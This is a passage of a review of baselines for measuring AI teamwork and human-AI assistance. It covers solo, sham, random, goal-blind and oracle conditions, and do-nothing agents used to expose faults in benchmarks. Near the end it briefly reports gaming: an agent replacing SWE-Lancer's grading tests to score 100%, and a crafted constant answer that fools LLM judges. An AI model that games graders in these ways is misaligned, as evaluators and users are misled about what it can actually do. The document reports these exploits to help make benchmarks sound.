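This design largely avoids the regression problem in TeamBench. Wu and colleagues use the solo result to choose the tasks, but they calculate the drop between two later conditions. A lucky solo run can admit a task that the model usually can't solve, but that affects both conditions. Treating the solo score as 100% and subtracting the baseline score from it would mix the loss from teamwork with the effect of selecting successful runs.

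The baseline scores also suggest that CooperBench's results may not apply to newer models. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in an ordinary team at nearly all the tasks it had completed alone, while the GPT-5 pairs in CooperBench solved 42% fewer tasks than one agent. The tasks are too different for this comparison to measure progress, but Astra's result shows that a capable model can join a team without large losses.

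### What makes a solo run fair

A fair solo run depends on the claim. To show that dividing the work is better than giving it to one agent, researchers need to keep everything else the same:

- **Budget:** The solo agent gets the total that the whole team may use, including what the team spends on messages and checking.
- **Information:** It receives everything that any team member knows at the start.
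- **Tools:** It can do everything that any team member can do.
- **Attempts:** If a verifier can send work back for another try, the solo agent can also review and revise its work.
- **Preparation:** Researchers spend as much effort on the solo agent's instructions as on the team's.

Khatua and colleagues repeatedly revised their team instructions after studying failures. If they gave the solo instructions less attention, the comparison favoured the teams, which makes the teams' poor results more convincing.

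A larger budget may not help a solo agent that stops early or loses track of a long task. Researchers can test several budgets and plot the score for each. They can also use the second agent's budget for another independent solo attempt and let the agent choose which result to submit.

Comparing at equal time makes more sense when there is a deadline. Suppose a job takes one agent 100 steps. Two agents divide it evenly, but each also needs 15 steps to coordinate, so each takes 65 steps and the team takes 130 in total. With a total budget of 100 steps, only the solo agent finishes. With a deadline after 65 steps, only the team finishes. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures total steps used and the second measures time to finish.

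CooperBench is closer to an equal-time comparison, because two agents work in parallel with up to 100 actions each. However, its success rate does not measure speed, so a pair that finished in half the time would score no higher.

Assistance benchmarks also usually give a solo agent and a team equal time. CHAIC gives the main agent the same number of frames with or without a helper, although the pair can do twice as much in them. This is reasonable for testing whether a helper makes its partner better off, but it does not show that a helper is a better use of computing power than a more capable main agent.

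### Tasks that permit cooperation and tasks that require it

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes tasks that one agent could complete alone from tasks that need every team member. In one layout of Overcooked, either player can make and serve soup alone, so cooperation is optional. In the "forced coordination" layout, neither player can reach everything needed to make a soup, so they have to pass items across a counter.

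A high score where cooperation is optional does not show that the players cooperated. Biswas and colleagues therefore count how often one player's action makes another's possible. They describe each action by its preconditions, the facts that must be true beforehand, and its effects, the facts it makes true. Two actions by different players are interdependent if:

effects of the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's later action

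Suppose one player puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up. The first action makes "onion on counter" true, and the second needs it to be true. The handover is constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the second player doesn't just put it back down for the first to take.

Biswas and colleagues tested four trained agents with a model of human play.

| Agent | Reward, cooperation optional | Constructive handovers | Reward, cooperation required | Constructive handovers |
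|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 7.5 | 200 | 35.0 |
| MEP | 140 | 1.1 | 180 | 29.5 |
| HSP | 160 | 4.5 | 180 | 30.0 |
| FCP | 100 | 6.0 | 120 | 24.0 |

Where cooperation was optional, HSP earned 60% more than COLE with fewer handovers. The contrast appears even larger for MEP, but its figures may contain a copying error, because the paper gives identical handover counts for MEP playing with a copy of itself. With human players, the correlation between reward and constructive handovers was 0.81 where cooperation was required and 0.19 where it was optional.

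The high correlation is partly a result of the task's design. If every soup needs handovers, teams that serve more soups will almost always make more handovers. The low correlation is more informative because it shows that reward is a poor measure of how much the players relied on each other when they had a choice.

An agent that makes few handovers can still be useful, though. Two cooks who work side by side and never exchange an onion can still serve far more soup than one. But the count could also be low because one player does all the work while the other stands idle. A solo run would distinguish these cases, but the paper's results do not include one.

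Where cooperation was optional, the agents also failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the exchanges that human players started. These missed exchanges slowed the team only if they would have been faster than working separately, which a count of handovers does not measure.

### When solo and random both score zero

A solo agent and a team with a random partner can both score zero on a task that requires two agents. The random partner could make the necessary handovers, but it almost never makes enough of them. If a soup needs four handovers and a random partner has an independent 10% chance of making each one in time, the team would complete one soup in 10,000 attempts on average.

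Counting individual handovers would distinguish the random partner from an absent one, because the random partner would average 0.4 useful handovers per attempt and an absent partner would make none. A trained partner that averages two has learned something, even if it has not yet helped to finish a soup.

A team may also score zero because it was tested on too few episodes. If it fails all 12 of its test episodes, its true success rate could still be as high as about 22%, using a one-sided 95% limit.

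Like an oracle helper, a single program that controls both bodies can show that the task is possible. It resembles a solo agent with a second body, because it has no partner to communicate with or predict. If the program scores 90 and two separate agents score 40, the 50-point difference estimates what the agents lose by having to coordinate. If the program and the separate agents both score zero, the task may be too hard, or the program may be too weak to show what two bodies can do.

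## What is the right comparison when the partner is a person?

The right comparison depends on the claim. To show that an assistant helps someone, researchers need to know how well that person does alone. To show that the help comes from what the assistant does rather than the person's belief in it, they also need a comparison with a sham or random assistant. To show that the person still contributes something, they need a score for the AI alone, much like the solo runs in studies of AI teams.

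### What a person changes

Unlike CHAIC's simulated main agent, which never detects that a random helper is useless, a person will probably notice after a few pointless actions, then ignore the helper or take over its share of the work. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes this pattern in earlier research on shared control. Operators who did not trust an agent, or did not want the effort of predicting it, took back large parts of the task. Someone who has taken back the whole task will score about the same with any helper, so a tie between a trained helper and a random one may only mean that people stopped using both.

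People also learn during a session. If everyone works alone first and with the assistant second, improvement from practice will look like help from the assistant. Researchers can vary the order or assign different people to each condition. Separate groups avoid the problem but require more participants, because some people are much better at the task than others.

A person's belief that a capable assistant is helping can also change the score, even if the assistant does nothing, because the person may try harder, relax or take more risks.

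### Person alone, sham assistant and AI alone

The scores below are invented.

| Condition | Score |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 50 |
| Person with sham assistant | 54 |
| Person with real assistant | 62 |
| AI alone | 70 |

People score 12 points more with the assistant than alone. A sham assistant produces 4 of those points, so the other 8 come from what the real assistant does. But the AI scores 8 points more alone than with the person, so someone who cares only about the result should let it work alone.

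A sham assistant plays the part of a placebo, the inert pill that drug trials use to separate a drug's effect from the effect of taking something. The closest equivalent is a system that claims to help and does nothing. A random assistant is less inert, because its bad suggestions take time to read and its actions can get in the way:

Random assistant's score − solo score = effect of belief − cost of distraction

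Suppose a person scores 50 alone. If belief in the assistant adds 4 points and distraction subtracts 6, the person scores 48 with a random assistant. A real assistant that brings the score to 50 then beats the random one by 2 points without improving on the person's solo score.

A sham assistant also has to be convincing. Participants would almost immediately spot one that suggested random chess moves, but they might take longer to spot one that gave sensible-looking advice about a different position. Researchers can check whether the sham was convincing by asking participants afterwards which assistant they thought they had.

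### Experiments with sham AI

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments, with 369 and 100 participants. People solved word puzzles either with no system or with an interface that supposedly used AI to adapt to them. No AI was present, and the puzzles were equally difficult in every condition. People who believed they had AI support expected to do better, and afterwards still thought they had.

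Participants with higher expectations solved more puzzles. This correlation is weak evidence that the sham improved anyone's performance, because people who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect a good score.

In a later experiment, reported in *AI Enhances Our Performance, I Have No Doubt This One Will Do the Same* (2024), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues told participants that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance at telling letters apart, though again there was no AI. Participants did somewhat better with the sham AI whichever description they had heard, but the evidence for a difference was not conclusive. A model of their decisions suggested that they gathered more information before answering. Telling people that an assistant is poor may therefore not remove the effect of believing in it.

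### Building with and without an assistant

*AssistanceZero* tested assistants with 16 people in Minecraft, a block-building game. Each participant could see the plan of a house and built that house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each of three helpers. The helpers, who could not see the plan, were an expert human player, an AI trained to imitate a human assistant, and the study's own AI, which predicts the goal and the person's next actions and then plans ahead.

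The study varied the order of the four conditions to balance out the effects of learning. It measured the number of blocks participants placed or broke, divided by the number when they built alone. Participants also rated each helper from 1 to 5. The table shows these ratings beside results from a separate test with a simulated person.

| Helper | Rating by people | Blocks placed or broken by simulated person |
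|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Imitation-trained AI | 1.7 | 241 |
| Planning AI | 3.1 | 179 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | – |

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the planning AI than they did alone. The simulated person needed to place and break 27% fewer blocks with the planning AI than alone, and less than 2% fewer with the imitation-trained AI.

The study had no sham or random assistant, but the imitation-trained AI unintentionally came close to being one. Participants did not know whether the helpers differed, and they described this AI as not helpful at all. The planning AI's higher rating is therefore unlikely to come just from having an assistant present. But because participants could tell that the imitation-trained AI was useless, it does not control for the belief that one is being helped as well as a convincing sham would.

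Dividing by the solo result compares each person with themselves, but the ratio then depends on which build came first. Suppose an assistant does nothing and practice reduces the number of blocks from 100 to 90. The ratio is 0.90 for someone who built alone first and 1.11 for someone who built alone second. The average is almost exactly 1, so varying the order removes nearly all the bias. The ratios still vary between people, which makes a small effect hard to detect with 16 participants.

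### Team score or the person's score?

A helper can raise the team's score while lowering the person's own. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people play a game in which a person and an AI agent catch moving targets worth up to 15 points each. The sparse version had at most 5 targets available at a time, and the crowded version had at most 15. Catching a target did not make a new one appear sooner, so each target the agent caught left one fewer for the person.

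The "Ignorant" agent planned its route without considering which target the person was chasing. It resembles a goal-blind helper, although in this game both players share the goal of scoring as many points as possible. Four other agents avoided the person's chosen target. Omit did only that, while Divide also kept to the half of the field away from the person, Delay paused between targets, and Bottom-Feeder went for low-value targets.

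In the sparse game, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent and almost as high with Omit. In the crowded game, teams scored slightly higher with Omit than with the Ignorant agent, but the difference was inconclusive. People's own scores were lowest with the Ignorant agent in both versions.

Each participant played with two agents and chose a favourite. In the sparse game, people chose the Ignorant agent in 20% of its pairings and Omit in 65%. In the crowded game, the figures were 23% and 62%. A large gap between the two players' scores made people less likely to choose an agent, as did stolen targets in the sparse game. Neither the person's score nor the agent's score clearly predicted the choice.

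Mayer and colleagues did not report how people or agents scored alone. The invented numbers below show why that matters.

| Condition | Person's points | AI's points | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | – | 40 |
| AI alone | – | 65 | 65 |
| With agent that ignores the person | 20 | 52 | 72 |
| With considerate agent | 32 | 38 | 70 |

Both agents raise the team score well above what the person scores alone, and both lower the person's own score. The agent that ignores the person beats the considerate agent by 2 points in team score but lowers the person's score by 12 points more. Most of its team score comes from its own fast play, since it would score 65 alone.

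The team score is the right measure if the person only wants the job done, for example if they need plates on a table and do not care who carries them. The person's own score matters more if they are practising, are responsible for the result, or enjoy the work. Reporting both scores takes no extra runs, and in Mayer and colleagues' study it also shows that a considerate agent caused little or no loss in team score.

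Scores alone would still leave out much of what people cared about. Predictions of which agent a person preferred were right 62% of the time when based on measures from the game, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right more than 80% of the time when based on questionnaire answers, such as whether the agent felt like a teammate.

### Beating the person or beating the better of the two

A person with an AI can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Researchers use two measures to separate these results. Augmentation is another name for the gain over solo, while synergy uses a stricter comparison:

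Synergy = score together − the better of the two scores alone

Suppose an AI answers 90% of questions correctly and a person answers 70% correctly. The person overrules the AI on 20% of questions but spots its mistakes no better than chance. Together they get 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% right. Augmentation, the gain over the person alone, is 16 points, and synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, is −4 points.

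Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found the same pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower the score when the AI was better.

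These experiments predate current AI systems. If the pattern still holds, stronger AI will make synergy harder to achieve, because the AI will outperform the person on more tasks.

Comparing the combination with the better of the two measured solo scores is also slightly too strict in small studies. If the person and the AI both truly score 70, and each measurement has a standard error of 3, the higher of the two will average about 71.7. A combination that also truly scores 70 would then appear 1.7 points worse on average. Researchers can avoid this by using one set of tasks to find out which is better and another to make the comparison.

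The answer key can also favour the AI. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief disruptions of sleep in recordings of brain activity and other body signals. The professionals worked without AI, with an AI that gave only its answers, and with one that also explained them. Both the AI alone and the professionals with AI significantly outperformed the unaided professionals. But this result was scored against the same clinical standard used to train the AI, so the AI may have learned that standard's peculiarities as well as how to recognise a disruption. Kraft and colleagues also scored the results against a consensus of several annotators, which is a useful check.

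The timing of the help also mattered. When experts used the AI to review marks they had already made, explanations improved the median accuracy for individual events by about 30% compared with answers alone. But reviewing took longer, and most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

In physical tasks, even augmentation can be negative, meaning that a person does worse with an AI partner than alone. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and its tests included real people controlling one of the characters. A person with a language-model partner took about 1.1 times as many steps as a person alone, and 1.5 times as many as two people together. Two people needed roughly 27% fewer steps than one, so the tasks left room for a good partner to help.

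### What remains when the assistant is gone

An assistant can raise someone's score without teaching them anything. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) studied this with Connect Four and Othello in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*. Only the Othello study had a comparison group without AI. In that study, 111 people could consult a chat assistant based on GPT-5.5 while they finished a partly played game against a program that made the best possible moves, and 100 others played alone. Both groups then finished two similar games without help.

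The assistant could show the best next move on request. In the first game, people with the assistant finished with an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.52 for those without it, so augmentation was 5.74 discs. Synergy was not really possible, because nobody could improve on the assistant's moves.

In the later games, the group that had used the assistant scored only 0.25 discs more, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to +1.09. The 90% interval is about −0.45 to +0.95, so the result would have shown the groups to be equivalent to within one disc if Li and colleagues had set that margin in advance. Both groups had practised on the first game, so the result compares practice with AI to practice without it and does not show that people learned nothing.

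The assistant's effect on how people rated their own play lasted longer than its effect on their scores. After the unassisted games, people who had used it rated their success at 2.95, compared with 2.51 for the others, although the two groups had played almost equally well. A study that relied on self-ratings would have found a lasting benefit that the scores do not show.

People who asked the assistant for solutions more often scored higher with it (a correlation of 0.38) and lower later without it (−0.22). People who explained their own thinking in at least 40% of their messages later scored 1.78 discs more than the group that never had AI. Li and colleagues did not assign anyone to explain their thinking, so these people may have scored higher because they were more engaged. Still, an assistant designed only to raise the assisted score could encourage requests for solutions, which went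 with weaker play afterwards.

### Do simulated partners give the same verdict?

A simulated partner can be a poor substitute for a person if it does much better or worse than a person when working alone. *AssistanceZero* compared several simulated builders with real ones. After ten minutes of building alone, people had completed 80% of the house. A simulated builder trained only to maximise its score had completed 99%, one trained only to imitate people had completed 41%, and one that combined imitation with planning had completed 75%. The solo score limits how much a helper can add, so comparing the simulated partner's solo score with people's is a sensible first step.

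In *InteractiveWorld*, a simulated person carries out household tasks by following an assistant's instructions. Wang and colleagues repeated 36 of its 120 tasks with three real people, who controlled the same character in the simulator. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with each assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays the simulated person in this comparison, as it does in the main benchmark.

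| Assistant | With simulated person | With real people, average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8 | 25.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 25.0 | 27.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4 | 21.3 |

The best and worst assistants are the same whether the partner is simulated or real, but the two in the middle swap places. With Claude Fable 5.1 as the assistant, the simulated person and a real one had the same outcome on 84% of tasks on average, and two real people had the same outcome on 85%. Given how often each succeeded, unrelated outcomes would match only about 52% of the time, so this is good evidence that the same tasks were hard for the simulated person and for real people.

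The study can support a broad ranking of assistants, but it is weaker evidence that simulated and real partners produce equal scores. Wang and colleagues note that they did not run an equivalence test. With Claude Fable 5.1, one of the three people completed 15 tasks and the simulated person completed 13, and their outcomes differed on 6 tasks. The 90% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about −6 to +17 percentage points, so the study cannot rule out a 10-point difference between simulated and real partners.

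Simmons and colleagues plan a more direct test of rankings. In their spacecraft-landing game, one partner controls the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can take over the whole task. They trained agents with simulated partners that, like people, react after a delay and miss small changes in speed or tilt. They have designed a study with human players so that they can compare its rankings with those from simulated partners.

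Even matching rankings would not show that the assistants help people by the same amount. In *InteractiveWorld*, the simulated person completes 0% of tasks without assistance, but it is instructed to follow the assistant and not to act on its own intentions. A real person asked to clear up a laboratory could read the labels and start work. Wang and colleagues report no results for the three people working without an assistant. The 42.6% these people achieved with Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore a team score, and the gain over working alone could be much smaller.

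## What do these comparisons reveal about a benchmark's design?

A random helper's choices don't depend on what its partner wants, so any credit it earns comes from the task, the scoring rule or the software that carries out those choices. Researchers can use it to test the benchmark as well as the helpers. An agent that does nothing, gives the same answer every time or cannot see the task can serve the same purpose. A "null policy" is any agent that lacks the ability under test by design.

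Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for a sound benchmark in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The scoring should count a success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, seven violated the task condition and seven the scoring condition. If a null policy scores well, the benchmark violates at least one of these conditions.

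### Four readings of the random and solo scores

In an assistance benchmark, the random score has to be read next to the solo and oracle scores. The scores below are invented.

| Pattern | Solo | Random helper | Oracle helper | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random far above solo | 20 | 50 | 75 | Almost any second agent earns credit |
| Random equal to solo, high oracle | 50 | 50 | 80 | There is room to measure skill |
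| Random equal to solo, low oracle | 76 | 76 | 78 | The helper hardly matters |
| Random below solo | 50 | 35 | 80 | The task punishes interference |

CHAIC's furniture task, in which the main agent wants every piece, fits the first pattern. A gain over the solo baseline in this task is evidence that a strong second agent was present, and a helper has to beat the random helper to show anything more.

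Six other CHAIC tasks have the second pattern, which suits a benchmark because careless help barely raises the score and good help raises it a lot. But the three scores do not show what makes the help good. A helper might do well by understanding its partner or just by carrying more.

When the oracle also scores close to solo, the benchmark can't separate good helpers from bad ones, unless the oracle is poor. No CHAIC task has this pattern in its transport rate, but efficiency improvement can also hide a good helper's advantage, because it divides the gain by the larger of the solo and team scores. If the main agent delivers nothing alone, a pair gets 100% whether it delivers one object or ten. In the obstacle task, where the main agent delivers 7% alone, the GPT-4 helper had a transport rate of 42% and the oracle 60%, but their efficiency improvements were 89% and 87%.

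A random helper that scores well below solo is too easy to beat. Suppose an idle helper scores 49 in the bottom row of the table. A trained helper that scores 48 beats random by 13 points, but it may have learned only to stay out of the way. The benchmark's harsh penalty for interference isn't necessarily a fault, since a clumsy helper in a small real kitchen would also do harm.

### A good score without knowing the goal

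CHAIC is supposed to test whether a helper can work out its partner's goal and physical limits by watching. Its rule-based helper does not try to work out the goal. In the task with no constraint, the share delivered was 53% when the main agent worked alone, 64% with the rule-based helper, 65% with the best language-model helper, which used GPT-4, and 77% with the oracle. The rule-based helper therefore closed 46% of the gap between the solo and oracle results, and the GPT-4 helper closed 50%.

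The same comparison for all eight tasks gives the following percentages.

| Task | Goal-blind score | GPT-4 score | Oracle score | Headroom closed, goal-blind | Headroom closed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 64 | 65 | 77 | 46 | 50 |
| Low target | 66 | 70 | 82 | 48 | 61 |
| High target | 35 | 38 | 49 | 26 | 42 |
| High container | 45 | 49 | 69 | 25 | 38 |
| High goal location | 35 | 36 | 61 | 21 | 24 |
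| Shopping | 49 | 58 | 61 | 50 | 88 |
| Obstacle | 44 | 42 | 60 | 70 | 66 |
| Moving house | 65 | 69 | 76 | 81 | 88 |

The GPT-4 helper led by an average of 3 points across the eight tasks. If the results are independent, the standard error of that average is 1.8 points, so the lead could be due to chance. So in most of these tasks, a high score is weak evidence that a helper understood what its partner wanted.

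Shopping is the most likely exception. Each shop sells fruit, baked food or drinks, and all but one of the main agent's items come from a single category. A helper that sees the main agent pick up an apple can therefore guess most of the list. The main agent wanted 74% of the objects the GPT-4 helper delivered, compared with 44% of those the goal-blind helper delivered. The GPT-4 helper also scored 9 points higher.

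The goal-blind helper did well in the task with no constraint partly because CHAIC does not deduct points for wrong deliveries. The main agent wanted only 15% of the objects the helper delivered. The helper delivered about one wanted object and more than five unwanted ones per episode, if we multiply the average scores as before and assume ten wanted objects. The main agent delivered about as much as it did alone, so the helper's extra trips apparently hindered it little.

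*From Strangers to Assistants* subtracts half an object's value for each wrong delivery. Applying that penalty here would lower the score from 64% to about 37% with the goal-blind helper and from 65% to about 44% with the GPT-4 helper. Both would be worse than no helper, while the oracle would still score about 74%. These are rough estimates, and a helper that knew about the penalty would probably leave alone any objects it was unsure about.

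In CHAIC's defense, the oracle beat the goal-blind helper by 11 to 26 points in every task, so knowing the goal could still matter. Du and colleagues also report how many of each helper's deliveries the main agent wanted, and conclude from this that every helper except the oracle was poor at working out what the main agent needed. The benchmark therefore collects evidence of how well helpers infer intentions, but the transport rate mostly doesn't reflect it.

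However, the oracle's lead combines the benefits of having the true goal, perfect object recognition and information about the task's progress. Two extra runs would help separate these advantages, one with the true goal and ordinary vision, and the other with perfect vision and no goal. The effects of the goal and of vision may not add up, because being told that someone wants apples is of little use to a helper that can't recognize them.

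The existing results suggest that knowing the goal matters. In the task with no constraint, the oracle delivered fewer objects per episode than the goal-blind helper (about 4.5 versus 6.4), but roughly four times as many wanted ones. If the oracle's main advantage were finding objects more easily, it would probably have delivered more objects overall.

To measure what a helper gains by understanding its partner, researchers can use the goal-blind score as zero:

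Share of the gap closed = (V(helper) − V(goal-blind)) / (V(oracle) − V(goal-blind))

The GPT-4 helper closes 8% of this gap in the task with no constraint and 75% in shopping. This measure still reflects differences in vision and planning, but it no longer rewards fetching objects indiscriminately.

### Random key presses in CogArena

Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CogArena*, used a random agent to find faults in their scoring. Their benchmark has ten psychology experiments that AI agents complete in a web browser, as online participants do. In the composite score, which runs from 0 to 100, completing the experiment counts for 15%, accuracy relative to people for 35%, and behavioural "signatures" for 50%. Signatures are patterns that people reliably show, such as making fewer mistakes when a task is easier.

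The random agent is a script that presses a random valid key on each trial. It ran ten times on each task and got a mean composite score of 31.31. More than half of that, about 16.6 points, came from finishing the experiments, which the script always did. Another 4.5 points came from accuracy and 10.2 from signatures.

The credit for finishing can produce a misleading ranking. Qwen3-VL, one of the four language models in the main study, averaged 26.4, below the random agent. It left many experiments early, but averaged 48.3 in the 41 of its 100 sessions that produced enough data to measure signatures. A reader who saw only the overall composites might conclude that random key presses resembled human behaviour more than the model's answers did.

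Fernandez and colleagues also changed four scoring rules because the random agent had passed them too easily in an early run. One rule applied to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. It had required only that the agent cooperate at least some of the time. An agent that chooses at random for 15 rounds has a 1 in 32,768 chance of never cooperating, so it would almost always pass. The new rule requires the agent to cooperate more than half the time after its opponent has cooperated.

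The other three rules applied to a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Fernandez and colleagues tightened two of them, so an agent now has to make more discoveries and repeat fewer combinations than random play would. They dropped the third, which was supposed to detect a preference for elements that lead to many others. Random play passed that rule because it happened to select those elements often.

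In the later set of 100 random sessions, the random agent passed 15 of the 384 signature tests that could be run, or 3.9%. This is close to the 5% expected from false positives alone, so the repairs seem to have worked. The agent still averages 0.184 out of 1 for signatures, mainly because an effect in the expected direction earns half marks even when it is not statistically significant.

A random agent can also beat models on a task with no obvious fault. In CogArena's foraging task, the player decides when to leave a patch whose rewards are running out. All four models in the main study scored below random because they almost never left. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 77.7 in its only run, compared with 32.6 for random play, so the task can reward good decisions.

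### Doing nothing in a customer-service benchmark

τ-bench tests whether an agent can deal with a simulated customer, for example by changing a flight. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to look up the rules and refuse. The benchmark counts these tasks as successes if the database stays the same, so an agent that returns only empty replies also passes.

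Zhu and colleagues found that this do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks. An agent could pass another 2% of the airline tasks by copying out the entire database, because they were graded by searching the reply for an exact piece of database text.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 14 runs on 50 airline tasks. An agent using Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but at least seven runs scored below the do-nothing agent's 38%, including those using GPT-5 (30%) and o3 (20%). A lower score does not necessarily make these agents less useful than the do-nothing agent, which fails every task that requires a change to the database. Another agent might complete many of those tasks but wrongly grant some of the impossible requests. Reporting scores separately for tasks that require a change and for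 impossible requests would show the difference.

The benchmark's developers have since changed its scoring and its tasks. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a new version published shortly before the do-nothing result, divides the scoring into checks on the database, the information the agent gives the customer, the agent's actions and other requirements written in plain language. These checks can catch an empty reply, but only in tasks that use them.

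According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), the March 2026 release added plain-language requirements, judged by a language model, to the scoring of 112 retail tasks, but only 40 of those tasks contain any. The airline tasks kept their existing checks on the database and required information. The developers revised the airline tasks themselves, however, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) counts substantive changes to 29 of the 50. The written policies that agents must follow did not change.

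The do-nothing agent still passes many airline tasks in a more recent audit. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested 146 airline and banking tasks. In 24 airline tasks, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged. One of them also requires the agent to give the customer some information, but the other 23 have no further check, so doing nothing earns full marks. If the audit covered the usual 50 airline tasks, that is 46% of them, up from 38% in the original benchmark. One way to repair these 23 tasks would be to require the agent to explain its refusal.

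### Constant answers and missing observations

A language-model judge can also create problems. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the correct answer to some questions is "not applicable". Zhu and colleagues found that the benchmark's judge accepted an empty reply to these questions.

A constant answer can also beat real ones when a language model is the judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a single answer, unrelated to any of the questions, achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares pairs of chatbot answers. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench. The researchers designed the answer to exploit the judge, so other fixed replies would not necessarily win. Still, a high win rate alone does not prove that answers are useful. The paper calls for protections against this kind of cheating.

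Another useful null policy acts without seeing what happens. If every match in a team game starts from the same position against the same scripted opponent, a team can win by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. Its score would not be evidence that the players had watched the game or each other. Changing the starting position between matches would make memorised moves less useful. Similarly, CogArena generates a new sequence of stimuli for each session in its randomised tasks.

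Fernandez and colleagues also tested directly whether agents used the screenshots. They repeated four CogArena tasks without them, leaving the agents only the page's text and a list of buttons and other controls. Composite scores fell by 31% to 53%, and the drop was statistically significant in three tasks. However, the score fell by 49% in a task about spotting fraudulent emails, even though the emails were available as text. Fernandez and colleagues therefore think the agents may have used the screenshots mainly to navigate the page.

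Results are harder to explain on one of the four tasks, in which the agent must judge which way a cloud of dots is moving but sees only one still image at each step. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a still image contains no motion, so an agent that relies on it should do no better than chance. Gemini 3 Flash nevertheless beat chance in nine of its ten sessions with screenshots. GPT-5.6 Sol's composite implies an accuracy score of about 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 matches the average person. The still images may contain some other clue, such as dots bunching on one side, or the agents may have found the answer elsewhere on the page. Until researchers find the source, a high score on this task isn't good evidence that an agent can perceive motion.

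Researchers could run the same kind of test on CHAIC by making the main agent invisible to the helper and leaving everything else unchanged. If the helper's score stayed the same, that score could not have depended on watching the main agent.

### Shortcuts that a random agent misses

A benchmark that random helpers fail may still have a shortcut that a capable agent can use. Random choices rarely form a consistent strategy, so they are unlikely to expose a scoring rule that rewards one.

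An earlier version of CogArena's foraging task gave a higher accuracy score to agents that stayed longer in each patch. Staying longer is better only up to a point, but the models stayed on 96% of decisions and scored higher on this measure than on any other in the task. A random agent leaves too often to benefit in the same way, but an agent that always stays would have revealed the fault immediately. Fernandez and colleagues removed the measure from the accuracy score.

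A similar weakness seems to remain in CogArena's picture-memory task, in which the agent says whether it has seen each picture before. One signature rewards a low rate of false alarms (new pictures that the agent calls old). An agent could pass without remembering anything by answering "new" every time. The random agent passed this test in one of ten sessions. Gemini 3 Flash passed in eight of ten but never showed that it could tell old pictures from new ones. The task tests that ability separately and gives it four times the weight, which limits the effect on the score.

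Random and do-nothing baselines can miss shortcuts that require considerable skill. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace the tests used to grade its work and score 100% without completing any jobs. An agent that did nothing or typed at random would almost certainly never replace the tests, so its low score would make the benchmark look sound.

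Zhang and colleagues looked for less obvious faults by testing scoring programs with "near-misses", which are correct solutions with one step removed or one detail slightly changed. In 33 of the 146 airline and banking tasks, the scoring rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted at least one near-miss. On average, it caught only 53% of the near-misses in those tasks.

The same problem appeared in two benchmarks of command-line work, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science. Doing nothing failed in all 72 tasks the researchers could check, but nine of those tasks accepted a solution that broke one of the task's requirements. Even a benchmark that passes these tests may have other faults, because near-misses cover only the mistakes that researchers thought to include.

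An assistance benchmark could also use a near-miss baseline, a competent helper with a slightly wrong goal. In CHAIC's shopping task, this helper could collect drinks when the main agent wants fruit. If it scored almost as well as the same helper with the right goal, the task would not be testing whether a helper knows what its partner wants, even if a random helper scored badly.

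## Which baselines should a study run, and how should it report them?

A study should at least run the main agent alone, with a competent helper that ignores the goal, with the helper under test, and with that same helper given the true goal. Other conditions help explain the result. The study should report the score in every condition and describe any random helper precisely enough for someone else to rebuild it.

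### An ordered set of conditions

Each row of the table adds one ingredient to the row above.

| Condition | What it adds | What the change in score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | – | – |
| Idle helper | A second body | The effect of presence |
| Random-action helper | Movement | Accidental help and interference |
| Random-plan helper | Software that carries out plans | Skilled execution |
| Goal-blind helper | A sensible choice of plans | Planning without knowledge of the goal |
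| Helper with inferred goal | A guess at the goal | The benefit of watching the partner |
| Helper with true goal | The right answer | The cost of wrong or late guesses |

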